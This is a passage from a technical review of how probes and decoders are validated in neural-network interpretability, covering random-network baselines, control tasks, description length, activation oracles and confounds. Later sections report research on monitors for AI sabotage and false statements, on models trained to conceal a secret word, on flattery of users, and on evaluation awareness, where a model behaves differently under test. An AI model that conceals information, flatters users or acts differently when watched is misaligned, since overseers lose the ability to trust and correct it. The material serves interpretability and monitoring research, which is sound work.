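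The match in accuracy is less striking than it looks. Sederberg and Nemenman scaled the pulses so that both rates produced the same average activity, which typically made the pulses in slow trains about twice as strong as those in fast ones. As they acknowledge, this meant that even the first pulse carried information about the rate. The only noise came from the timing of the pulses. In simulations by Najafi and colleagues, modest noise was enough to mask the information that inhibitory neurons received through random connections, and decoding from them was then less accurate than decoding from excitatory neurons.

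Najafi and colleagues also found a change that a fixed random network can't explain. They followed three mice over 35 to 48 sessions, and decoding accuracy rose as the mice got better at the task. This is like comparing a trained network with the same network earlier in training, and it suggests that learning added something even if random wiring could have supplied much of the final accuracy. Sederberg and Nemenman propose a further test in which the experimenter changes the rates the animal must tell apart. In their simulation, switching to 10 and 20 pulses per second changed whether a neuron was selective in 22% of cases on average, whereas neurons wired to represent a particular choice should keep their preferences.

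### Probes on a hundred random networks

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports that 16 of 8,064 locations in a scan of a dead salmon appeared to respond, but none did after correction for the number of tests.

Such corrections don't help when a probe succeeds on an untrained network, because the information it reads really is in the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares the trained network with untrained ones. The experimenter fits the same probe to many networks with different random weights and uses their scores in place of the shuffled scores in the permutation formula. The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

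In the first task, linear probes predict whether a film review is positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. The probes are trained and tested on 1,000 sentences with ten-fold cross-validation. At every layer of the trained network, they do much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on the random networks. This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent set of numbers, so the average reflects which words the review contains, and words such as "terrible" are often enough to predict the label. The trained network's advantage grows in the later layers, where training may have helped by an amount too small for the test to confirm.

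In the second task, probes predict each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Accuracy in trained BERT peaks in the middle layers, as earlier researchers had found, and only these layers do significantly better than the random networks. Their lead over the random networks is much smaller than their lead over always guessing the most common label.

In the third task, probes predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of the language model pythia-160m, averaged over the tokens of the place's name. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then passes the embeddings through a series of blocks of layers. For this task the random networks keep the trained embeddings and have random weights only in the blocks.

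The embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45, which is about 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random blocks lowers the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks do better than the random ones, leading by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores in the final layers. The paper concludes that the model learns to represent more about space than its embeddings already contain.

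To show that the trained blocks made location easier to decode than it was in the embeddings, their last-layer score has to exceed 0.45, not just the random blocks' 0.38. Trained blocks that merely preserved the embeddings would score 0.45. A difference of 25 standard deviations can also be a small gain in R² if the random networks all score nearly the same.

### Which weights to randomise

The random networks in the place-name experiment kept their trained embeddings, while those in the sentiment experiment kept no trained weights, so the two comparisons measure different things. The table lists four common controls.

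| Control | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The design and the input | Did training, in any part of the network, make the variable easier to decode? |
| Blocks random, trained embeddings kept | What training stored about each token | Do the trained blocks do more with the embeddings than random blocks would? |
| Trained blocks, with a new random embedding each time a token occurs | The trained blocks, but no link between a token and its embedding | Does the score depend on which tokens the input contains? |
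| A partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Did later training make the difference? |

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these controls on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It evaluated sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a few active features at a time. To score each feature, a language model describes what seems to activate it, then uses the description to pick out examples in which the activating tokens are marked correctly. In the largest model, the AUROC for this task was similar for autoencoders fitted to the trained network and to versions with random weights, whether or not those versions kept the trained embeddings. It was near chance when each occurrence of a token had a new random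 embedding. The autoencoders could therefore score well without trained blocks, but only if each token kept the same embedding.

The trained and random networks did differ on another measure, the range of tokens that a feature responded to. In the random networks, a typical feature responded to one token or a handful of tokens at every depth. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Finding no difference in one score therefore doesn't show that trained and random networks represent their input in the same way.

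The size of the random weights matters too. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each block adds its output to a running total that starts as the embedding. Blocks with very small random weights add little, so the embedding reaches the last layer almost unchanged. Larger weights can make the embedding a small part of the total. Heap and colleagues found that networks whose random weights matched the mean and variance of the trained ones behaved more like the trained network than its own starting checkpoint did, and they suspect that the size of the weights was responsible. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings and varies the scale of the blocks' random weights, including the usual starting value. Researchers who use an untrained control should report the scale they chose, since it can determine how high a baseline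 the control sets.

A comparison with untrained networks needs more than one random network. Sederberg and Nemenman's networks differed only in their random draws, but their decoding accuracies were up to 17 percentage points apart. A trained network with an accuracy of 80% would have looked much better than one of them and worse than another.

### What the control changes in practice

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, tested six networks pretrained on large collections of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. They fitted the same linear probes to each network and to an untrained version of it, choosing the layer on validation data. On sleep stages and emotions, the untrained version matched or beat the pretrained network for half of the models. On emotions and imagined movements, no pretrained network beat a simple summary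 of the signal's power in five frequency bands.

Jeon and colleagues had built one of the six networks themselves. For imagined movements, its probe reached an AUROC of 0.708 at an early stage and only 0.507 at the output. The untrained version of the network had the same early peak, so the peak did not require learning. Without that comparison, the scores might suggest that the early layers had learned to extract the signal and the later ones had discarded it.

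In other cases, comparing individual layers shows an effect of training that an average would obscure. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) uses probes to detect text that a language model has memorised. A randomly initialised Pythia-70M, which can't have memorised anything, still produced an average effect of 0.188 across its layers, compared with 0.323 for the trained model, so about three-fifths of the average effect needed no training. But the random network's effect peaked at 0.327 in the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, while the trained network's peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the sixth. Very little of the effect in the deeper layers can therefore have arisen without training.

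*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer difference between trained and random networks in a search for readable features in three language models. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random networks' scores to similarities between input embeddings, which random layers preserve.

### Why random rotations test a different claim

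*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations among the possible controls. Here the experimenter keeps the trained network and multiplies its activations by a random matrix *R* that preserves all lengths and angles, so that h′ = Rh and RᵀR is the identity matrix. This scrambles the individual units, but it makes no difference to a linear probe. For any probe with weights *W* and constants *b*,

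Wh + b = (WRᵀ)h′ + b

so a probe on the rotated activations can give exactly the same scores by using the weights WRᵀ. The usual penalty on the sum of squared weights is the same for *W* and WRᵀ, so even a regularised probe has the same best fit. A multilayer decoder can absorb the rotation into its first layer.

Rotations can test claims about single units. Suppose one unit is +1 or −1 depending on the hidden variable *s*, and a second is +1 or −1 at random, with value *n*. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives the units (s − n)/√2 and (s + n)/√2. Before the rotation, the first unit alone always identifies *s*. Afterwards, either unit alone is zero in half of the cases and so allows at most 75% accuracy. A linear probe on both units is still always correct, because their sum is √2 times *s*. If particular neurons are dedicated to a variable, they should predict it better than units in randomly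 rotated copies of the layer do. A linear probe can read the variable equally well from the original layer and a rotated copy, so equal probe accuracy is not evidence against the claim that the variable is linearly readable.

### How to read the gain over the control

A trained network may still contain plenty of information about a variable when a probe decodes that variable no more accurately from it than from an untrained network. In the part-of-speech experiment, much of the information was already easy to decode from the tokens and remained decodable after both the trained and the random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends looking at the trained network's gain in decoding accuracy over random networks, which separates what the network computed from what was already available in its input. A probe with no gain can still serve as a monitor that flags certain inputs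 if its user doesn't care where the information came from.

The gain can be negative. If the toy network had learned to repeat only the third cue and discard the other two, a probe would do worse on it than on a suitable random network, which passes on all three. Training would have changed the representation a great deal by removing information the task didn't require.

A small gain in accuracy can be a large improvement when the control's accuracy is already close to 100%. A rise from 96% to 98%, for example, halves the number of errors. Decoders for the two networks can also score equally but make different mistakes. Conditional probing can check for this by measuring what the trained layer adds to a decoder that already has the embeddings or a random layer's activations.

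Comparisons between architectures also need untrained controls, because designs can differ before they learn anything. *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (Reddy, 2026) measured how much of the step-to-step movement in recurrent networks' activations is, on average, predictable from their current state. At random initialisation, the share was 66% in a simple Elman network and about 27% in the GRU and LSTM, two designs with gates that control what the network retains. After the networks had learned to copy sequences, it was 55% in the Elman network and about 94% in the other two. Training reversed the order, so the final ranking can't have been present from the start. The same check would work for decoding accuracy, although this statistic measures something else.

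### When an untrained network scores at chance

Some variables have no connection to the network until training creates one. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) studied small networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each of the ten digits. It tested whether a decoder could identify which digit an output neuron stood for using only how its incoming weights compared with those of the other nine.

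Lässig built 1,000 networks of each of three kinds: untrained, trained in the standard way, and trained with dropout, which randomly silenced 20% of the hidden units at each training step. For each network, he calculated how similar the weights of each pair of output neurons were, and shuffled the order of the neurons so that the decoder couldn't use a neuron's position to identify its digit. He trained the decoder on 800 networks and tested it on the other 200.

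The decoder identified the digit 10% of the time in untrained networks, which is exactly chance. It was right about 25% of the time after standard training and about 75% after dropout, although the two kinds of trained network classified digits almost equally well. The untrained score is at chance because the random weights of all ten neurons come from the same distribution. Nothing about a neuron's weights can indicate "seven" until that neuron has been trained to respond to sevens, so the decoder's entire advantage over guessing must come from training. A probe for sentiment, by contrast, may beat chance even on an untrained network, because the review contains evidence of its sentiment whatever the network's weights are.

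Another method compared each network's similarities with the average from five reference networks, trying all 3,628,800 ways of matching up the neurons. It identified 12% of the neurons in untrained networks, 38% after standard training and 100% after training with dropout. With only ten test networks of each kind, the 12% could easily be due to chance.

Lässig also decoded each input pixel's distance from the centre of the image, using the similarities between the pixels' outgoing weights. R² was about zero in untrained networks, 0.844 after standard training and 0.695 after training with dropout. It is unclear why dropout made these distances harder to decode even though it made the digits easier.

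## How powerful the decoder should be

Probing an untrained network shows how much of a score the input can account for, but not how much of the computation the decoder did. In the two-coin example, a linear probe can't tell from the coins themselves whether they match, but it can once a layer has a unit that is active only when they do. A decoder with a hidden layer succeeds in both cases because it can compare the coins itself, so its score doesn't show whether the network compared them. But a linear probe would also do badly on a network that had worked out the answer and stored it in a form that no weighted sum can read.

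A strong decoder may learn the task itself, while a weak one may miss information that the network contains. Researchers disagree about which risk matters more, partly because they want decoding accuracy to measure different things.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a decoder can learn by memorising. Their control task keeps the inputs and the possible labels of the real task but assigns the labels at random:

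1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. For each word, draw one of the real task's labels at random.
3. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence, in the training and test data alike.
4. Train the same kind of decoder on the same activations to predict these labels, and score it on held-out sentences.

The control task for parts of speech uses the same 45 labels as the real task, in about the same proportions. "Run" might always be labeled an adverb and "the" a plural noun. Neither a word's grammar nor its context predicts its label, so a decoder can succeed only by identifying the word and applying the label it had in training. The best attainable score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

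A permutation test can't measure this. If an experimenter shuffles the labels separately for each occurrence of a word, the training data contain no rule that carries over to the test data, and even a huge decoder scores at chance. A control task does contain such a rule, but one unrelated to language.

Selectivity is a decoder's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for decoders trained on 39,832 annotated English sentences to read the first layer of ELMo. The table gives percentages.

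| Decoder | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, limited to ten combinations of the activations | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

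The hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on parts of speech and by more than 21 points on random labels. It also increased the number of weights from about 46,000 to over a million. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, since its 71% accuracy on random labels is far higher than guessing among 45 labels would give.

Dropout was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It made the linear probe more selective but the probe with a hidden layer slightly less so. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better and lowered performance on the real task by 0.1 points. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also helped, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than learning a separate label for every word.

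The choice of decoder was less clear on a harder task, in which the decoder has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, while a decoder with two hidden layers scored 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9. Cutting the training data significantly lowered accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that an experimenter might prefer the less selective decoder here, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

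Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. When a linear probe predicted parts of speech from ELMo, its accuracy was higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit from being able to identify the word, which is harder from the second. A probe on an untrained network applied to ELMo's word vectors was almost as accurate as the probe on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

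The subtraction supports that suggestion, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Accuracy on the control task was 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second, and that difference accounts for the second layer's entire lead in selectivity. A layer can become more selective just by making words harder to identify. The reversal was also less clear on the harder task, where the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

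### The case for the strongest decoder

Pimentel and colleagues argue that experimenters should always use the best decoder they can train. A decoder's loss gives only a lower bound on mutual information, so a weaker decoder gives a worse estimate. They see no difference between finding that a decoder has learned the task and finding that the representation contains the answer, because no decoder can extract information that the representation lacks. For each estimate, they trained 50 decoders of different depths and widths and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

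They agree that a score needs a comparison, but they would change the representation instead of the labels. A control function *c* replaces each activation vector *R* with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word regardless of its sentence. The experimenter trains the best possible decoder on each version and calculates the gain,

gain = H_q(T | c(R)) − H_q(T | R)

where T is the label and each H_q is a decoder's loss in bits. For the grammatical relation between two words in English, the labels had an entropy of 4.48 bits. The loss was 1.00 bits with fastText's fixed word vectors and 0.45 with BERT's, so the gain was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the entropy. It was positive in all eleven languages, which it had not been for parts of speech, but in Turkish it was only 0.05 bits.

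Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A lookup table can solve a control task almost perfectly by returning the label it has stored for a word, or the most common label if the word is new. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of cases, the table is right about 97.5% of the time. Real tasks are less regular because the same word can take different labels, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Selectivity also favours decoders that memorise poorly, even though learning a language involves memorising a lot of words.

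In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the decoder with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, though the correct label was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this decoder was powerful enough to combine separate signs of plurality and of being a name, and so produced a category that the network hadn't represented. Pimentel and colleagues reply that it made fewer errors overall than the linear decoder, so relying on the linear decoder would mislead more often.

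The argument for the strongest decoder is sound if the aim is to estimate the total information in a layer. But the data processing inequality makes that total a poor guide to what a network has computed, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. They think researchers should try to define how easy information is to extract. They note that counting a decoder's layers is not an adequate measure, because a single hidden layer with enough units can represent almost any function.

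Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) try to reconcile the two sides in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction, since a decoder's loss can be low either because the representation is informative or because the decoder fits the relation well. They also find that selectivity, when measured in loss instead of accuracy, estimates mutual information with nearly the same error as Pimentel and colleagues' gain.

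The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, in which case no decoder could predict them. But in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, the activations reveal the word, and the word determines the label. Selectivity is meant to capture how well a decoder exploits this dependence, which the derivation assumes does not exist.

Zhu and Rudzicz also used multilingual BERT to rank more than 10,000 decoder settings by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as strong agreement because two rankings by the same criterion, one measured in accuracy and the other in loss, had correlations just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. A more natural reading is that the ranking depends a good deal on both the criterion and whether it is measured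 in accuracy or loss.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well decoding works and how much effort it takes. They calculate how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who has only the activations. A decoder shortens the message, but the receiver needs the decoder too, and a more complicated decoder takes more bits to send.

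Their online code avoids having to send the decoder's weights:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on the decoder's design, training method and random seed.
2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a decoder. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both sides train a decoder on all the labels transmitted so far. Since they use the same seed and data, they get the same decoder.
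4. The sender uses this decoder's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the decoder gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label. The description length is the total number of bits.

The experimenter can compute the message's length without sending it, by training a decoder on each growing portion of the data and adding up its losses on the next block. Voita and Titov's first block held a thousandth of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total covered so far. With 950,028 words and 45 parts of speech, the first block has about 950 labels at 5.5 bits each, or about 5,200 bits.

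Suppose 100 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks that end at labels 10, 20, 40 and 100. With one layer's activations, the decoder's loss per label is 0.5 bits on the second block, 0.2 on the third and 0.1 on the last. The description length is 10 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 25 bits. With another layer, the losses are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, so the description length is 10 + 9 + 12 + 6 = 37 bits. Both decoders reach the same loss, but the second layer's description length is greater because its decoder needs more examples to reach it.

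Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a decoder that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Signals from ELMo | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Length, real task | Length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

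With the word vectors, the decoder was more accurate on random labels than on parts of speech, yet the random labels took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten decoder sizes on these vectors. Accuracy was no higher on the real task than on the random labels in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Description length was also consistently shorter for the first layer than for the second, although selectivity had been higher for the second. The layers' order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

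They also used a variational code, which includes the weights in the code length. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for those that needn't be precise, and fitting it removes units the decoder doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, the decoder's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the variational and online codes as the two standard methods for neural networks.

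The online and variational codes usually agreed. One exception was a comparison of the trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For the second layer, the online code was shorter with the trained network (55 against 65 thousand bits), but the variational code was slightly shorter with the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

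Description length is a better measure of how easy a variable is to extract than the accuracy of one large decoder, but it still depends on the experimenter's choices, including the number of labels. The early blocks, where the decoder is still learning, account for a smaller share of the total length when there are more labels. A layer whose decoder needs many examples will therefore look worse in a small dataset than in a large one.

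### Matching capacity to the question

An experimenter can also train decoders of many sizes and plot accuracy against complexity. For parts of speech in ELMo's first layer, accuracy rises only from 97.0% with the restricted linear probe to 97.3% with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so a simple decoder can read almost everything that these decoders can. For grammatical dependencies, accuracy keeps rising with complexity. If the curves for two layers cross, one layer is better for simple decoders and the other for complex ones, and a single score would not show this. Researchers can measure complexity by the number of units, the length of the variational code or the accuracy on a control task, and these measures may disagree. Dropout is meant to restrict a decoder, but it raised the one-hidden-layer decoder's control accuracy from 92.8% to 93.4%.

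The right capacity depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Someone checking whether a representation leaks a person's gender should use the strongest decoder an attacker could train, since Xu and colleagues found that attributes hidden from one family of decoders could usually still be recovered by others. A linear probe or a very small network is better for testing whether the network's next layer could easily use a variable, because a large decoder might do computations that the next layer can't. A decoder with the same architecture as the network is suited to testing what a network of that design could learn from its inputs.

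For a monitor, the best decoder is the one that works best on the cases it will be used on. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four decoder designs to detect when a language model states something it has reason to think false. The simplest was a set of linear probes reading one token, and the largest was a small transformer reading many tokens and layers. They report that greater capacity and more training data each improved detection of sabotage by AI agents. The largest design also received more of the activations, so capacity alone may not explain its advantage.

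### Decoders as large as the network

Some decoders are now complete language models. LatentQA is a method for training a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it from narrow subjects, such as the instructions a model had received, to questions of any kind. Their activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. The experimenter records activation vectors from the target and writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by one placeholder token for each vector. After the oracle's second layer, the experimenter adds each recorded vector *v* to the oracle's own activations *h* at its placeholder:

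h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, so the vector always has the same length as the activations it is added to. Further training teaches the oracle to use these vectors. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, including questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and tasks of predicting the tokens just before or after the recorded ones.

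An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of each variable, but an oracle can attempt questions it wasn't trained on. One test applied an oracle to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

The dilemma of decoder capacity is sharpest for the oracle because it has billions of weights and has already learned about grammar, geography and much else. It can reach a correct answer in two ways that reveal little about the target. It can reconstruct the target's input text from the activations and answer from that text, which is called text inversion, or it can rely on facts from its own training.

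### Testing where the answers come from

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested decoders trained on LatentQA's data, first on a benchmark from earlier work. In this benchmark, the target is given text about a subject, such as a country, and the decoder has to give a related fact, such as its currency. A decoder with the activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% over six kinds of fact. The same language model also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. With Ministral, the decoder averaged 61% and the text-only version 68%.

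They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer of Llama's activations, and asked an ordinary copy of Llama to answer from the reconstruction. This copy also averaged 64%, although it did significantly worse on two of the six kinds of fact. Success on this benchmark therefore shows that the activations preserve the input text, which there was already little reason to doubt.

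A fairer test needs facts that the target has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of made-up people, gave them prompts about those people, and asked the decoder about each person's attributes. When the attributes fitted the background that a name suggested, the decoder got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it got 3% right. When the attributes were also invented, it got none of the countries or the other five attributes right, even though the target had learned them.

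They also reversed the arrangement and taught the invented facts to the decoder but not to the target. The decoder gave the invented answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing among them would match at least 10% of the time. The decoder may have guessed or remembered these facts, but it can't have read them from the target, which never learned them. This reversal is a useful control for any decoder that has knowledge of its own.

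Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle more broadly and got a more encouraging result on their own version of the shuffled test. On the openly available models, the oracle answered about 14% of the questions correctly, versus about 5% for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it answered 35%. The oracle had never encountered the made-up people, and the shuffling made their names useless as clues, so some of the information must have come from the activations. The openly available targets could answer over 80% of such questions themselves, so the oracle missed most of what they could report. The oracle may not be the only reason for this gap, because the targets fell to near chance when the researchers asked the questions in yes-or-no form.

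Tests on more practical problems were discouraging at first. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong and made up details when pressed, and that text inversion explained many of their apparent successes. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of the poor scores to the metric. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But its AUROC was 0.83, so the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" still separated flattering from non-flattering cases well.

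To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions. A language model splits a passage of the target's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. Replacing LatentQA's questions with these raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. These questions still need a text-only baseline, because a skilled reader can sometimes guess how an argument will continue.

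In the game with the secret word, a decoder could likewise guess the word from the target's hints. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) therefore also included targets that wrote uninformative text. An oracle trained on the original model still recovered the word well from targets trained to give hints. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a related kind of decoder, which describes an activation vector in words without being asked a question. On twelve models that concealed a word, its descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although it had not been trained on those models.

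Bersia and Gaintseva also found that more specialised training can make an oracle worse. For one group of targets, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret word, and to 35% for those trained on a target with the same word. This may be because a signal present in every training example doesn't help the oracle tell the examples apart, so it learns to ignore that signal. Linear probes could still decode the word from the activations of an oracle that failed to name it.

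Simple probes remain hard to beat when the question is known in advance. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracles further on particular classification tasks, and the oracles consistently did no better than linear probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar finding by Chalnev. His decoder wrote descriptions specific enough to pick out the right activation vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same vectors.

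## Confounds: when the decoder reads something else

A decoder of suitable capacity can beat both shuffled labels and an untrained network by relying on a confound instead of reading the hidden variable. A property C is a confound for a hidden variable Y if C and Y are related in the data, the decoder's input carries C, and the researcher's claim is about Y rather than C. Whether a property is a confound therefore depends on the claim. The word "terrible" is a useful clue for a program that only has to sort film reviews into positive and negative, but it is a confound for the claim that a network followed the reviewer's argument.

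### Why the usual checks miss it

Suppose that in the toy case, where each of the three cues is right 70% of the time, the network also sees a lamp. A wiring fault makes the lamp match *z* in 95% of the recorded rounds. If the activations retain both the cues and the lamp, a probe does best by always following the lamp. Even when all three cues contradict it, the lamp is right with probability

(0.95 × 0.027) / (0.95 × 0.027 + 0.05 × 0.343) ≈ 60%

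The probe's accuracy is 95%, although the cues alone allow only 78.4%.

The probe also scores 95% on held-out rounds from the same recording, because they come from the same faulty room. A better split can fix leakage between splits, but no split of these rounds removes the lamp. Shuffling the labels doesn't help either, because it breaks the lamp's relation to *z* as well as the cues'. The shuffled scores gather around 50%, so the true score looks highly significant. An untrained network would also pass on the lamp's signal, so probing one might raise suspicion. But this control would not reveal a confound that only a trained network makes easy to decode, such as the topic of a text.

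After someone repairs the wiring, the lamp is unrelated to *z* and the probe's accuracy drops to 50%. The activations still contain the cues, so a new probe fitted to rounds from the repaired room would reach 78.4%. The confound had inflated the first probe's score and kept its guesses from depending on the cues.

### Evaluation or benchmark format

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave differently in the two, which would make safety tests less informative. To look for it, researchers have trained linear probes to separate benchmark prompts from prompts that people typed to a chatbot. But benchmark prompts usually have a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and chat prompts rarely do, so a probe could separate the two by layout alone.

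In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied context (evaluation or ordinary use) and format (benchmark or conversational) separately. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. To put ordinary requests into benchmark format, Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The conversational evaluation items were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

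The probes read the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of each set that they classified as "evaluation" at layer 24. The first figure is for a probe trained in the usual way, only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, and the second is for a probe trained on all four sets.

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Benchmark questions: 98.8%, then 98.5% | Rewritten ShareGPT requests: 94.5%, then 7.2% |
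| Free-form | MuTual opening lines: 0.0%, then 100.0% | ShareGPT requests: 0.0%, then 0.0% |

The usual probe sorted the prompts by format. It misclassified nearly all the ordinary requests in benchmark format and missed every conversational evaluation item. Its 98.8% score on benchmark questions didn't reveal this problem. Devbunova didn't hold out any of those questions for validation, because a probe can easily score nearly perfectly on them using format alone.

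Length and tone don't explain the result. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat requests, so Devbunova selected chat requests of matching length. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout left the share classified as "evaluation" near zero. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the false-positive rate from 55–70% to about 94%. The results were almost the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

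### Testing the retrained probe

Training on all four sets cut the false-positive rate from 94.5% to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the new probe learned to recognise the context. But the new design left another confound. Both sets of ordinary requests come from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts do, so a probe could classify all four sets correctly by recognising ShareGPT's subject matter, whatever the format. Devbunova tested the new probe on a random 20% of the same pool, so the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

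The benchmark-format prompts have a further confound, since DeepSeek wrote all of the ordinary-use prompts and none of the evaluation prompts. The perfect score on MuTual is also a reason for doubt. The MuTual prompts are only the opening lines of dialogues, without the reasoning task that made the dialogues test items. It is hard to see how a model could infer from such a line that it is being evaluated, but a line of dialogue is easy to distinguish from a request to a chatbot.

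Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that developers use to test safety. Both probes classified 0% of these evaluation prompts from new sources as "evaluation". This is evidence against the retrained probe, but it isn't conclusive, because the prompts are worded like a malicious user's requests, and a model that recognises many tests could still mistake them for real requests.

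A stronger experiment would draw each of the four sets from several sources and leave out one source at a time during training. DeepSeek could also rewrite the benchmark questions, so that its style appears in both contexts. Devbunova's results strongly suggest that the usual probe reads format, but they don't establish what the retrained probe reads, and, as Devbunova points out, they don't show that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

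### Harmful requests and their phrasing

Probes that flag harmful requests have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven open models. Each classifier was trained on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

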